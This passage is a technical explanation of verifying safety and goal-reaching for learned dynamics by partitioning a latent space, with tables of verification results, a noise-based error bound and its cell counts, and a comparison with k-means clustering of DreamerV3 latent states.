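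| System | Satisfies | Undecided | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | 99.999% | At most 0.001% | 8 minutes |
| 6D | 100% | 0% | 30 minutes |
| 6D with an obstacle | 47% | At most 53% | 70 minutes |
| 26D robot | 48% | At most 52% | 104 minutes |

The figures are averages over five trials. In the robot test, one latent cell near an obstacle contained the starting points of both a safe and an unsafe trajectory. Labeling such a cell either "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for some of its states.

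The compression saved time and also helped prove that the system reaches the goal. The method could not prove this when it partitioned the original 3D space using dynamics learned from data. Some coordinates change so slowly that the model had to allow a state to remain in its cell, and a path that stays there forever never reaches the goal. The two-dimensional latent space mixes slow and fast coordinates, which removed these loops. In the original 6D space, a coarse partition verified only the goal region itself after 51 minutes.

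All these systems have only two or three underlying degrees of freedom, so two latent dimensions lose little information. The team leaves open how to handle noise in the latent space and how to choose control actions. The model also has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to check whether a failure probability is below 0.01.

### When smooth noise gives a bound

Reed and colleagues' method does not work with noise, but some kinds of noise make it possible to bound the error in probabilities. Smooth deterministic dynamics are not enough for such a bound, as we saw in the corridor example. Suppose instead that for any two states x and y, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most L · ‖x − y‖. This holds, for example, when the density of the next state changes smoothly with the current state.

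In a cell of diameter d, any two states then have next-state distributions at most L · d apart. The finite model's probabilities are an average over the states in the cell, so they are also within L · d of each state's own probabilities, whatever the visitation weights. Using L · d as ε in the corridor's bound gives the classical result for partitioned stochastic systems:

error in the H-step reachability probability ≤ H · L · d

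For an MDP, L must hold for every action, and each cell must be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The bound then covers all policies, including those that produced no rollouts. If the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from counts instead of computing them exactly, the estimation error must be added to the bound.

For example, suppose the state lies in a cube with sides of length 1, and its successor is a function of the state plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. If the function never increases distances, L is 1/(0.1 · √(2π)), or about 4. To keep the error below 0.1 over 50 steps, d can be at most 0.1/(50 · 4) = 0.0005. A small cube with side a has diameter a√n in n dimensions, so each direction needs 2,000 · √n intervals.

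| Dimensions | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 million |
| 3 | 42 billion |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 26 | About 10¹⁰⁴ |

An error of 0.1 is also far too large for a requirement of 0.01, and reducing it tenfold multiplies the number of cells by 10ⁿ. Weaker noise also requires more cells, because halving the standard deviation doubles L. Without noise, there is no bound.

DreamerV3's latent state does not have a smooth density of this kind. Because h is deterministic and z is discrete, only finitely many latent states can follow a given latent state and action. To use the bound, an analyst would need a world model that adds continuous noise to its whole latent state, and that noise would have to describe the environment correctly.

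### How this differs from k-means

| | K-means and counting | Partition with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a group | Known only for the sampled vectors | Known for every point in the cell |
| Transitions | Those that occurred in rollouts | Every one that the bounds cannot exclude |
| Likely mistake | Misses a real transition | Adds an impossible transition |
| Cost | Depends on the number of vectors and clusters | Grows exponentially with the number of dimensions |

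An analyst could bound the size of k-means clusters by clipping them to a fixed box, but this would not make them small in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions. A cube with sides of length 1 in 512 dimensions has a diagonal of 22.6. Halving it along eight of its coordinates produces 256 cells, each with a diagonal of 22.5.

For safety, the more important difference is how the two methods treat successors. Counting omits any transition that did not occur in the rollouts, while a partition omits one only if a calculation rules it out for every point in the cell. Keeping every transition that has not been ruled out can leave half of the space unverified, as it did in the tests with obstacles.

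The calculation is also slow. K-means only needs distances between vectors and centroids, and counting takes one pass through the data. Bounding the successors of cells took most of the time in Reed and colleagues' work, even with just two latent dimensions. For the robot, building the first finite model took about 11 minutes, and refining it ten times took another two hours. Model checking took less than a second each time.
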